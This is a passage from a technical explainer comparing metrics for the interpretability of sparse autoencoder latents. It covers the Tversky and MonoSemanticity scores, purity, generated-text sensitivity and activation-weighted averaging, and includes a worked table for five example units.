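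The Tversky score still depends on embeddings, because an autoencoder computes its latents from a network's embeddings and images with similar embeddings tend to activate similar latents. The score's correlation with the spread of those embeddings within a latent's active images was often around −0.9. It uses the network and autoencoder under study instead of an outside encoder, so it takes less computation and needs no additional model. But if an autoencoder has learned latents that mix concepts in a consistent way, the score may not detect the mixing.

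### Missed members

The table gives the new scores for the five example units. The MonoSemanticity scores use the invented similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. For the Tversky scores, we treat the five units as the only latents and assume that E's image from class 1 does not activate B and that none of E's images is from class 2. For C's purity, we use class 1 as the most common class, although all ten classes tie.

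| Score | A | B | C | D | E | Penalises missed members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary purity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
| Activation-weighted purity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence for class 1 (bits) | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.001 | yes |
| Correlation with class 1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.02 | yes |
| MonoSemanticity score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | no |
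| Tversky score | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.70 | no |

Scores that don't penalise misses can be higher for a unit that misses part of a class. If B's five images are the five most alike in class 1, B's MonoSemanticity score is higher than A's, although A responds to the whole class. E's Tversky score is high because four of its five images activate no other unit, so their lists of active units are identical. Such an extreme case is unlikely in a real autoencoder, which has thousands of latents, but it shows that a latent's Tversky score depends on the other latents' activations.

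In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for members of a concept that a latent misses, without labels or a written description. They collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, mostly its top examples, and have a language model write ten new texts with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. It estimates recall, treating the new texts as members of the concept.

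They tested a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity was measured on only ten texts, so chance could account for a good part of the 82. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3 percent chance of responding to five or fewer texts. The 23 are much harder to explain by chance, because even a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would respond to two or fewer only about once in 600 tries.

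The low scores could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, people compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts as indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83 percent of other texts that had activated the latent. The imitations therefore seem good enough, at least for the easily interpreted latents in this check.

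Average sensitivity declined as autoencoders got wider. Feature absorption is a known mechanism that could contribute to this decline. For example, a latent for mathematics does not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. Training for sparseness encourages this because absorption leaves fewer latents active. Absorption could raise a latent's purity or MonoSemanticity score by narrowing the inputs it responds to, while lowering its sensitivity.

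Sensitivity, by contrast, ignores false positives. A latent that is active on every token has a sensitivity of 1, so the score needs to be paired with one that counts false positives. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same objection to all evaluations that rely on generated inputs, because these favour descriptions that are too specific. Tian and colleagues also excluded about 79 percent of the latents they had sampled, either because the latents had fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens or because they often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

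### Averaging over latents

Papers that compare autoencoders usually average a score over all latents, so a latent active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on half of them. Zhang and Wang instead weight each latent by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the activation, and over 30 percent in some autoencoders.

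Zhang and Wang report that the most dominant latents are systematically less interpretable than the others and more redundant, meaning that several of them write in nearly the same direction. A plain average of interpretability scores hides how poorly these latents score. If 990 latents score 0.9 and ten score 0.2, the plain average is 0.89. If those ten supply 30 percent of the activation, the average weighted by activation is 0.69.

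In Pach and colleagues' experiments, the average MonoSemanticity score fell from 0.37 with one active latent per image to 0.07 with 50. But Zhang and Wang found that dominance tended to rise as fewer latents were active, in 17 of 18 combinations of autoencoder width and design for the language model GPT-2 Small. A sparser autoencoder could have a higher average score and still put more of its activation into its worst latents.

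Weighting by activation is easier to justify for latents than for rectified neurons, whose scale is arbitrary. Autoencoder training usually fixes the length of each latent's output direction at 1, so the activation equals the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. But the activation doesn't show whether the language model uses that contribution.
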